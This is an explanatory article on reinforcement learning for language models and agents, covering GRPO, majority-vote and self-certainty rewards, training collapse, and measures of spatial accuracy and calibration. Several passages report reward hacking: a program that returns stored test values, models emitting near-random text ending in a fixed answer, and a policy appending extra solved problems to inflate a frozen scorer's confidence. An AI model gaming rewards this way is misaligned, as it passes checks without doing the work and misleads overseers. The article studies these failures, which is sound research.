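# Training AI agents on text-level and self-generated rewards, and where these rewards fail

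## What the rewards measure and what they leave unmeasured

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving its output a numerical score, called the reward, and making high-scoring output more likely. A program or another model computes the reward. Developers use this method on language models that have already learned to predict text, and on AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and call tools such as search engines or mapping software. For agents, the reward often reflects the wording of the output, whether the agent finished, or how far the model agrees with itself. *Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* (Munir, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on satellite image analysis, argues that such rewards do not guarantee spatial accuracy, physical validity or reliable estimates of uncertainty. Whether this is right depends on how training uses the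 reward to change the model, and on what each reward leaves out.

### How a reward changes a model

The model being trained is the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates training by reward with a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. At first the heater switches on and off at random. Over many trials, the switching patterns that earned points become more frequent. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, and the action is the text it generates one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. One complete attempt, including any tool calls, is a rollout. Language models usually receive one reward, at the end, for the whole rollout.

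A reward means little on its own, since a score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. Trainers therefore compare it with a baseline. Proximal policy optimisation, an older method, estimates the baseline with a second network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO the trainer samples several rollouts for the same prompt, scores each one, and computes an "advantage" for each:

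advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight rollouts are right and earn 1, while six are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right rollouts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far in one step. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, while *Spatial-Interactor* (2026), a paper that trains a model on questions about physical space, used eight.

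If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Lambert reports that many teams therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. *FIPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, notes that GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same credit, whatever it contributed to the outcome. If a rollout contains an invalid step but ends in a rewarded answer, training reinforces the invalid step along with the rest.

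Trainers usually add a penalty to limit how far the policy moves from the model it started from. They maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. To compute the divergence, they sample outputs from the policy and average the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for each output and the starting model's. The result is zero when the models are identical and large when the policy often produces text that the starting model was very unlikely to produce. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model; *DeepSeekMath* set it at 0.04 and *Spatial-Interactor* at 0.01. According to Lambert, many teams that train reasoning models have removed the penalty, partly because their rewards, mostly checks of final answers, are harder to exploit.

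### Where the reward comes from

A text-level reward is a score computed from the wording of an output, either by matching it to a reference text or by having a judge, a model that reads and grades it, assign the score. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026), a paper on training models to find targets on computer screens, uses one such judge, called a critic, to grade the written reasoning for qualities such as focus on the task, conciseness, and consistency with the action taken. The critic receives neither the image nor the target's position, so, as the paper acknowledges, its score measures textual consistency and not visual correctness. The researchers limit this problem by counting the critic's score only for attempts that succeeded.

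Task-completion rewards go to any rollout that reaches a state counted as finished. Lambert describes a program for computing Fibonacci numbers that earns a reward of 1 if it passes three tests, on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The finishing condition can be much weaker. In *Spatial-Interactor*, a tenth of the reward goes to any response that contains some reasoning and an answer in the right form, even if the answer is wrong.

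An internally generated reward comes from the model's own outputs or probabilities, so it needs no label or outside check. The simplest version is the majority vote, in which the trainer asks the same question many times and gives a reward of 1 to every rollout whose final answer is the most common one. If five of eight rollouts answer 41 and three give the correct 43, the five wrong ones get the reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call such rewards intrinsic and show that they sharpen the model, moving probability towards the outputs it already favoured.

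Unlike all of these rewards, an external check gives a result that does not depend on the model's beliefs. Examples include running a program and measuring how far a stated position is from the true one. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. He and colleagues give the example of indefinite integrals, which can be very hard to find, although a computer can test a proposed answer by evaluating it at a few sampled points. They add that a compiler does not become less reliable as a check when the model improves, whereas a reward computed from the model's own probabilities can reflect only information the model already contains.

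Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training on checks of this kind. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a short program extracts the final answer from the response, and the reward is 1 if that answer equals 77. Lambert was part of the group that coined the term, which first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name suited mathematics but not programming, where a test can recognise many correct solutions without comparing them to a stored one. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) credit RLVR with much of the recent progress in mathematics and code, but report an open dispute over whether it adds reasoning ability or mostly brings out what the model had already learned.

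These categories overlap. The Fibonacci tests reward completion but are also an external check, and comparing an extracted "77" with a stored "77" is mechanically a text match. The important difference is how fully the comparison establishes that an answer is correct. Matching the string is enough to check a sum, but two descriptions of where things are in a street can share nearly all their words and still disagree about left and right.

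### Spatial accuracy, physical validity and calibration

Spatial accuracy is how closely stated positions, extents and distances match the true ones. The size of an error in distance or area is usually measured relative to the true value. *ROAM-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that explore a scene and answer questions about it, converts numerical answers to common units, then accepts a distance within 2 metres or 20 per cent of the truth, whichever is larger, and a floor area within 5 square metres or 25 per cent. If the true distance is 30 metres, any answer from 24 to 36 metres passes.

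The standard measure for a predicted region is intersection over union, the area it shares with the true region divided by the total area the two cover. If two ten-by-ten squares are offset sideways by five, they share 50 units of area and cover 150, which gives one third. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* scores a predicted region at 0.6 times its overlap with the target, plus 0.4 if the region contains the target's centre. For paths, *RynnUnify* (2026), which trains a model for robots, uses the discrete Fréchet distance divided by the length of the true path. This distance is roughly the widest gap between two paths when one follows both from start to end and matches their points to keep that gap as small as possible.

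Physical validity is the consistency of a result, and of the steps that led to it, with physical law, units and measurement conditions. It has no single score. One applies a set of tests, any of which can fail:

- Units must agree, so that nobody adds metres to feet or reads a length as an area.
- Values must lie in a possible range. A surface cannot reflect more than all the light that falls on it (unless it also emits some), and no temperature lies below absolute zero. Instruments and formulas have narrower ranges of their own, outside which, as Munir and colleagues stress for satellite products, a plausible number may mean nothing.
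- Conserved quantities must balance. A reservoir that takes in 12 million cubic metres of water and releases 9 million has to hold 3 million more, after allowance for rain, evaporation and seepage.

Passing these tests does not make a result true, since a wrong inflow and a wrong outflow can balance perfectly well.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 per cent of them should be correct. If only 70 per cent are, the gap is 20 percentage points. A common summary, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by stated confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence may not help distinguish correct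 answers from incorrect ones, as when a model is right 70 per cent of the time and states 70 per cent confidence in every answer.

Some of these properties are much harder to measure than others. Distance, overlap and calibration all require true values, and calibration requires them for many answers. Unit and balance checks can use the numbers in the agent's own work, so they are available even when nobody knows the right answer.

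### Equal rewards and reward hacking

If two outputs receive the same reward, training on that reward gives no reason to prefer the true one. The mathematics of the KL penalty makes this exact. He and colleagues start from the known solution to the penalised objective, in which the fully trained policy gives each output its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Write p for the starting probabilities, q for the trained ones and r for the reward. For any two outputs a and b it follows that

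q(a) / q(b) = p(a) / p(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

When the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so if the false output was three times as likely as the true one before training, it is three times as likely afterwards. In real training, two effects unrelated to truth can change this ratio. An update on one output also shifts the probabilities of similar ones, and the GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* divides by output length, which reinforces each token of a short rewarded answer more than each token of a long one.

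Two correct responses can also receive the same reward when only one is well reasoned. *Thinking with Spatial Code for Physical-World Video Reasoning* (2026) compares two responses to a question about where a washer lies from an observer's point of view. One works out the observer's position and facing direction and projects the washer into that frame. The other wrongly reads left and right off the axes of the room. Both arrive at the correct answer, "front-right", so a reward for the answer alone gives them the same score. The paper adds a rubric for the reasoning, with a deduction for lucky guesses, that scores the sound response three times as high as the other. A reward for correct answers alone also ignores confidence, so a correct answer given with 55 per cent confidence earns as much as one given with 99 per cent.

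An incomplete reward can still be useful. If true outputs match the reference text or win the vote more often than false ones, training on the match or the vote will raise accuracy. A developer can also break the tie by adding a term for the missing property. *AgroOmni* (2026), a paper on models for farm imagery, weights task accuracy at 0.8 and spatial consistency and correct format at 0.1 each. When the rollouts tie on everything else, even a small spatial difference decides the update despite the term's low weight, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group.

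When a false output receives a higher reward than a true one, training favours the false one, and more optimisation strengthens the effect. This is called reward hacking, where the reward rises without the achievement it was meant to measure. It can happen without any intention to cheat. Rollouts vary, some score well in a way the designer did not foresee, and each update makes that behaviour more common. In the example above, a Fibonacci program that merely returns stored copies of the three tested values would pass every test. Lambert connects the problem to Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones from the same task, whereas a model that has hacked its reward may also score well on new examples, as long as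 the same faulty measure is used.

The KL penalty slows this down but is a weak guard by itself. With β at 0.04, if optimisation runs to its end, an output that earns one point more than another has its relative probability multiplied by e^25, or about 72 billion. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact figure, and actual runs stop well short of this limit, but training still pushes the model towards the higher-scoring output. A higher β would give more protection against a bad reward, but the model would also learn less from a good one.

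### Two meanings of "not verifiable"

Developers often turn to judges and internal rewards because they consider a task not verifiable, which can mean two different things. Sometimes no correct answer can be defined. Lambert gives the example of qualities such as helpfulness, which require learned preferences. Two readers may disagree about a short poem on a goldfish, and no measurement would show that either is wrong. In other cases, a correct answer exists but costs too much or takes too long to obtain. He et al. study this second kind, which they define as verifiable tasks for which true labels are hard to get. Examples include determining how much of a valley was under water on a given morning and whether a forecast for next year will prove right.

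What a high reward shows depends on whether the task has a correct answer. If it has none, a judge can do no better than reflect its readers' preferences well. If it has one, a judge that reflects those preferences can still be wrong, and a thorough enough check on a sample of outputs would show how often. Spatial accuracy, physical validity and calibration on factual questions can all be checked in this way, so a shortage of labels is a reason to use a substitute reward but not evidence that the substitute is accurate.

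Munir and colleagues report no experiments to support their claim, so the nine cases below test how far it holds. The cases begin with mathematics and code, where a quick check can reveal what a substitute reward misses. They then move through images, robots and stated confidence to radiology, where checking is slower and mistakes do more harm.

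## Mathematics: rewarding the answer most attempts agree on

Competition mathematics suits a majority-vote reward. Most final answers are short, so a program can tell whether two attempts agree, and researchers can later compare the votes with the true answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method based on this reward. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the answers.

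### How the method works

TTRL repeats one cycle for each question:

1. The current model writes 64 attempts, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt.
3. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is true.
4. The trainer keeps 32 of the attempts and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer equals the label and 0 if it does not.
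5. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages and updates the model.

In TTRL, when a question comes up again, the updated model writes new attempts and a new vote sets the label, so the labels can improve along with the model. Older self-training methods took the vote once, with the starting model, and then trained the model to imitate the winning attempts. The accuracy of that first round of votes limited what the model could learn.

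The first gains, published in April 2025, were large for training without labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition. It also rose from 35.6 to 68.1 per cent on AMC, an easier competition set, and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems graded by difficulty. On MATH-500, it improved almost as much as the same model trained on the true answers to those questions. But some scores fell. Qwen2.5-Math-7B dropped from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and Mistral-Nemo dropped from 0.8 per cent to zero on AIME.

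Part of the gain may come from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model's score rose from 25.9 to 71.2 per cent while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, and an attempt that reaches the limit before stating an answer scores zero, so a model that merely learned to conclude sooner would score higher. He et al. cite a similar explanation, that early gains from internal rewards come from learning the expected answer format. The gain was 16.8 points on the hardest problems, against 45.4 on the easiest, a difference Zuo et al. attribute to the model's lack of prior knowledge for hard problems.

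### Why many rewards are right when the vote is wrong

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its most common answer was correct for only 37 per cent of the questions, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards matched those the true answer would have given. Zuo and colleagues use the term "lucky hit" for a correct reward that comes from a wrong label. Suppose the true answer is 43 and eight attempts give 41, 41, 43, 7, 12, 30, 58 and 96. The label is 41, the most common answer. The two attempts that answered 41 wrongly get 1, and the attempt that answered 43 wrongly gets 0. The other five attempts are wrong and get 0, as they should, so five of the eight rewards are correct. Weak models give many different wrong answers. The starting model's most common answer made up only 16.6 per cent of its attempts, so even when the label was wrong, most wrong answers differed from it and correctly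 got 0.

This explanation leaves out the direction of the update. All five correct rewards in the example are zeros, and only wrong attempts earn anything. GRPO gives each attempt that answered 41 an advantage of +1.73 and every other attempt −0.58, including the one that correctly answered 43. Training on this question makes the scattered errors rarer, but it also makes the correct answer rarer and 41 more common. Training can directly favour correct answers only on questions where the vote is right.

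### How repeated voting sharpens the model

An answer that gains probability in one round is more likely to win the next vote. He and colleagues work out where this leads, using the formula for the fully trained policy under a KL penalty, in which one extra point of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by e^(1/β). An attempt with the winning answer earns that extra point. If p is the probability that an attempt gives the winning answer before the update, the probability afterwards is

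p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

It follows that p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p), so the update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). The probabilities of the other answers all shrink by the same factor. This is an ideal update, in which the trainer keeps the votes fixed and fully maximises the objective.

With β = 1, each ideal update multiplies the odds by 2.72. Suppose a wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.40 and the correct one with 0.35:

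| Answer | Start | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Correct answer | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All other answers | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The model solves this problem in 35 per cent of its attempts at the start and 4 per cent at the end. If the correct answer had started at 40 per cent, the same arithmetic would have raised it to 93 per cent. The bottom row also gives the share of lucky hits, because only those attempts receive the right reward. The protection they provide disappears as the model becomes more certain of a wrong answer.

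A β of 1 keeps the numbers readable, but trainers use far smaller values, which make each ideal update much larger. Real training takes one small step before the next vote, so the model changes much more slowly than it would under ideal updates.

### Whether the theorem's assumptions suffice

He and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. As training continues, the probability of the majority answer approaches 1, and the combined probability of all other answers shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. In their main text, they assume that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step.

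Those assumptions do not guarantee that the probability approaches 1. A probability that goes 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575, with each gain half the last, keeps rising but never reaches 0.60. None of these steps is larger than the ideal update, but that limit only caps how fast the probability can rise and sets no minimum speed. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that every step covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to the ideal update, and under that assumption the probability does approach 1.

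The stated speed also requires every step to be a complete ideal update. Near the end of training, if each step covers exactly the fraction η of the distance to the ideal update, the probability left for answers other than the majority shrinks by a factor of 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)) per step. This equals e^(−1/β) only when η is 1. With β = 1, the factor is 0.37 for complete updates, but 0.94 if each step covers a tenth of the distance. Even ideal updates only approach the final rate. In the table above, the remaining probability shrinks by factors of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41. The appendix wrongly applies the final rate to steps that have not yet reached it. This small error does not affect the limit, because even the first step, which is the slowest, removes a fixed fraction of the remaining probability.

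The theorem also uses the penalty differently from normal practice. It bases the penalty for each ideal update on distance from the current model, so the limit moves with the model, whereas trainers usually use distance from the starting model. With that fixed reference and β = 1, the probability of the majority answer in the example would reach 0.64 and stay there. But at the small values of β that trainers use, the stopping point is too close to 1 to matter. When He and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.005, it delayed the failure of training by only about 40 steps. Their default runs had no penalty.

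The assumption that the majority answer stays fixed is hardest to defend when each vote has few attempts. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.40, the correct one has 0.35 and the rest are too scattered to win, the correct answer wins outright in about 36 per cent of eight-attempt votes. An early run of such wins could change the majority answer. He and colleagues checked the assumption on four problems with 1,024 attempts per vote, which removes most of this chance variation. The majority answer stayed the same, and its probability rose from between 7 and 15 per cent to more than 98 per cent in 50 steps. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses the same chance variation, which differs from question to question, and notes that the field still lacks a formal framework for determining when self-generated labels are reliable.

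Another result from He and colleagues suggests that majority answers do change in ordinary training. If every question kept its original majority answer, the trained model could score no higher than the starting model does by majority vote. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8 per cent by majority vote over 1,024 attempts, but after TTRL its single attempts averaged 68.1 per cent. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3 and 48.9 per cent. (The paper describes the test as AIME 2024, but the trained scores are identical to those that Zuo and colleagues give for AMC.) The theorem treats each question separately, whereas in real training an update on one question also changes the answers to others, sometimes for the better.

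### From early gains to collapse

To see how long the gains last, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, which contains about 17,000 competition problems. One run based rewards on majority votes and another on the true answers, with eight attempts per problem. They tested both on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 attempts per question.

At first the majority-vote run matched or beat the run with true answers on all three tests. Then its test accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, and fewer of its rewards agreed with the true answers. This is called collapse, when accuracy falls while the reward rises or stays high. The researchers varied the randomness of the attempts, the batch size, the penalty and the number of attempts per vote, and nearly every setting eventually degraded. Although more attempts make a vote more reliable, they brought collapse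 sooner. Runs with 32 attempts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer remained stable for a full pass through the data. The most stable combination of settings still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

The theorem does not explain this fall. If the model settled on its original majority answer to each question, its accuracy would level off at that of the starting model's majority votes, which is usually higher than the single-attempt accuracy it began with.

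*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection with a majority-vote reward, using 32 attempts per problem. Accuracy on other tests peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75 per cent of the final accuracy from training on true answers. Then the reward and the model's divergence from its starting point both jumped, and accuracy fell. The researchers found that the outputs were now nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Giving the same answer on every attempt earns the full reward, even if the answer is wrong.

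Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They took the votes once, with the starting model, and trained against the stored results as labels. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the original method's. Because the stored labels differ from problem to problem, a model that gives the same answer to every problem earns little reward. Fixed labels alone may not be enough to keep training stable. He and colleagues froze the attempts as well as the votes and made 1,024 updates on this single batch. The reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three tests fell to zero.

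### Training on single problems

He and colleagues also trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, for 100 rounds. They tracked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether this answer was correct and only made the model more confident in it. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Where an answer improved, the attempt with the highest reward had usually been correct even while the greedy answer was wrong.

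These runs rewarded the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability it gave to the tokens of its own attempt, and did not use a majority vote. They therefore support the general idea that internal rewards amplify existing preferences, but do not show how often a majority vote would have changed an answer.

### Small training sets and wrong majorities

Whether training collapsed depended heavily on the number of problems. He and colleagues drew sets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k and trained on each for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. This meant 600 passes through the smallest set and just over one through the largest. Training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. Test sets are often small enough to fall within the stable range. When the researchers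 trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose on that test and on AIME 2024, without a collapse.

They then tested a case in which this training should have made the model worse. They sampled 64 attempts per problem from the starting model and selected 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong, favouring those where more than 40 per cent of the attempts gave that answer. In the first steps of training, the most common answer was right on one or two of the 32 problems, and after 100 steps it was wrong on all of them. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved, although almost every rewarded attempt had a wrong answer.

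He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set produces local overfitting, in which the model becomes certain of its answers to a few problems while its general behaviour stays much the same. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512.

This account has weak points. The researchers measured the divergence on the training problems, so this measurement does not show how much the model changed elsewhere. The model's scores on other tests rose, so its behaviour there must have changed somewhat. Memorising 32 wrong answers might leave other abilities unharmed, but it does not explain why they would improve.

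The researchers attribute the improvement to sharpening, which they say carries over to other problems and helps on those where the model's confidence already favours the correct answer. They also trained with the confidence reward on six single problems where the attempt with the highest reward was mostly wrong, and tested the model on two problems it had not trained on. Both answers changed from wrong to right. But the same two answers had improved in the 25 single-problem runs, so the model was probably close to solving these problems already. A comparison run with random rewards would help show whether agreement mattered, or whether any training of this kind would have improved the format of the answers.

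Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler reason for the stability of small sets. When they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the attempts at each problem soon agreed and earned equal rewards, so the model had nothing more to learn from. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the attempts still disagree, and giving the same answer to every problem becomes the easiest way to raise the reward. This would explain why learning from a few problems stops before it does harm, but not why training on wrong answers helped. None of these experiments shows where between 128 and 512 problems the change occurs, or whether it occurs at the same point for other models.

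### Model Collapse Step

Models differ widely in how long they can train on majority votes before failing. In experiments by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A version of the Qwen model trained further on worked reasoning still had more than 80 per cent of its rewards correct at the end of the run. The researchers propose using this difference to choose a base model for ordinary training with true answers, since fully training every candidate takes a lot of compute. They train each candidate on majority votes and record the Model Collapse Step, the step at which fewer than 1 per cent of its rewards are correct.

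Across seven models, those that collapsed later generally gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training. Collapse timing predicted the gain better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's success rates with 256 attempts and with one. To save time, the researchers chose settings that speed up collapse. The seven test runs took 662 steps in total and, by the researchers' estimate, 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for fully training all seven models.

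As defined, the test needs true answers, although the paper describes it as needing none. A program can count without labels how many attempts gave the most common answer, but it needs the true answers to count how many rewards were correct. A modest labelled set would probably be enough, so labelling need not cost much.

The correlation also rests on only seven models. In the faster version, three collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and four between steps 112 and 195, so the result may reflect a difference between two groups more than a consistent ranking of all seven. Qwen3-1.7B also lasted longer than the larger Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model outlasted its 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps. He et al. suggest that larger models are more sensitive to noisy rewards. If so, the collapse step partly measures how fast a model learns to exploit the vote, not only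 how much mathematics it knew beforehand.

### Bias in rewards a model gives itself

A majority vote can reward a wrong answer or withhold the reward from a correct one. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, used three measures to study these errors. One, the noise rate, is the average gap between the reward an attempt receives and the reward it should have received. It is zero when the vote is right, and otherwise equals the share of attempts that gave the majority answer plus the share that gave the correct one. In the worked example above, it is 0.75 at the start and 0.97 after three updates. The other two measures describe how closely the rewards follow the model's own preferences and whether undeserved or withheld rewards are more common.

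To separate the effects, they generated 375,000 arithmetic problems, started from correct rewards and added errors in controlled amounts. More errors lowered the accuracy the model reached, and enough of them caused collapse. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers, which pushes the model towards them, did more harm than withholding rewards from correct answers, which only weakens the push towards them. When the same model trained on its own votes, its reward errors grew over time, and a growing share of them were rewards for wrong answers.

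They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17k with several rewards and tested it on six sets of competition problems. The last column below gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of eight attempts was correct.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
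| Share of attempts with the same answer | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| The model's own judgement | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Two models combined | 37.5 | 52.8 |

Rewarding the majority answer raised average accuracy by more than 7 points, but the model could no longer solve some problems that it had sometimes solved before. Sharpening should cause this loss on problems where the correct answer starts in the minority. Training on true answers did not cause this loss.

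A vote also ignores how the losing answers are distributed. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises it for losing this information, and notes that the correct answer is not always the most frequent one. The obvious alternative is to reward each attempt with the share of attempts that gave the same answer. The most common answer still earns the most, even when it is wrong. In the worked example, the wrong majority answer would earn 0.40 and the correct answer 0.35. Tan and colleagues prove that, when the majority is wrong, this reward is closer to the true one than the vote is, as long as no other wrong answer is more common than the correct one. In their experiment, however, it did worse than the vote.

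Combining two models worked much better. Tan and colleagues averaged the two models' answer shares before choosing a label, used a mixture of votes and shares as the reward, and discarded some attempts that seemed unreliable. Performance dropped sharply when they removed the second model. The approach depends on the models making different mistakes, because if both prefer the same wrong answer, that answer still becomes the label.

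### Keeping the gains

The simplest remedy for collapse is to stop training before it happens. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1 per cent of their training problems, about 170, and used the true answers to find the step at which accuracy peaked. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every other test, so this small labelled sample was enough to keep most of the gain. They also trained on only the third of the problems for which the starting model's attempts agreed most. This selection needs no labels, and it prevented collapse through three passes. It led to accuracy comparable to that from training on the whole collection with true answers.

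*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes a related filter, which accepts a voted answer only when agreement is strong and separately marks some answers as wrong. These filters remove weak votes but can keep errors that the model makes consistently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also checks answers with external tools, which can overturn a wrong majority answer before repeated training makes it more common.

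## Mathematics: rewarding the model's own confidence

A majority vote works only when a program can extract and compare final answers. A reward based on confidence needs no final answer, because the trainer can compute confidence from the probabilities the model gives to tokens as it writes. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, which trains a model on such a reward alone. They reasoned that language models tend to be less confident on problems they cannot solve, so rewarding confidence might make correct answers more common.

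### What self-certainty measures

At each position in a response, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Intuitor compares these probabilities with a uniform distribution U, in which every token is equally likely. The reward, called self-certainty, is the KL divergence between the two, averaged over the response:

self-certainty = (1/n) × Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(n × V)) × Σₜ Σⱼ log(V × pₜ(j))

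Here n is the number of tokens in the response, V is the vocabulary size, and pₜ(j) is the probability of token j at position t. The score is zero when all tokens are equally likely, and it has no upper limit.

Every token in the vocabulary counts equally in this sum, so the score depends mostly on how little probability the model assigns to unlikely tokens, and much less on how much it assigns to the most likely one. In a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 2.08. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4998, 0.0001 and 0.0001 give a higher score, 3.57, although the model now splits nearly all the probability evenly between two tokens.

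Intuitor replaces the external reward in GRPO's advantage formula with self-certainty and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Unlike rewards for final answers, self-certainty scores almost never tie, so the model learns from every problem, even when all its attempts are wrong. The formula also divides by the standard deviation, which hides how small the differences between scores are. Four attempts with scores of 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 get the same advantages as four with scores of 21, 22, 23 and 24.

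### Results on mathematics and code

Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, with seven attempts per problem. For comparison, they trained the models with rewards for matching the true answer or the most common answer among the attempts. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model. GSM8K contains school word problems, LiveCodeBench tests writing working programs, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting a given program's output.

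| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor scored about 2 to 3 points lower than training on true answers on both mathematics tests, although the paper's abstract describes it as matching that training. On code it scored well ahead, even though none of these runs trained on code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it did better on code because self-certainty rewards the whole response, not only its result. After training with Intuitor, the models often reasoned in ordinary language before writing a program.

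The advantage on code may not be reliable. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems with self-certainty. Their model scored 6.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench, against 6.4 per cent for training on true answers, but on CRUXEval-O it scored 36.1 against 41.0. They measured these scores after 160 steps, when the self-certainty run was already past its best, so this is not a clean replication.

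In the original experiments, most of the gain in mathematics came early. After ten training steps, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 81.1 per cent on GSM8K and 61.8 per cent on MATH, slightly more than at the end. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent on GSM8K. Its first score was so low because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. It probably knew much of this arithmetic already and learned to give a readable answer.

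Even so, confidence seems to carry some useful information. Zhao and colleagues tried training with random rewards, a comparison missing from the experiments on small training sets, and accuracy collapsed. They also found that self-certainty was higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones, and that Intuitor widened this difference. But self-certainty rose on both correct and incorrect answers, so a high score did not mean the same thing after training as before.

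Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the model could exploit the reward. When a frozen copy of the starting model computed the scores, the policy learned after about 100 steps to add a second problem and its solution to the end of its answers. The frozen copy assigned very high confidence to this extra text, which raised the average score. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. When the current model computed the scores, training remained stable. Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation, but later experiments contradict that conclusion.

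### Rewards from entropy and probability

Several other methods reward confidence with different formulas. In the table below, yₜ is the token the model wrote at position t, and H(p) = −Σⱼ p(j) log p(j) is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Negative token entropy | −(1/n) × Σₜ H(pₜ) |
| Average log-probability | (1/n) × Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) |
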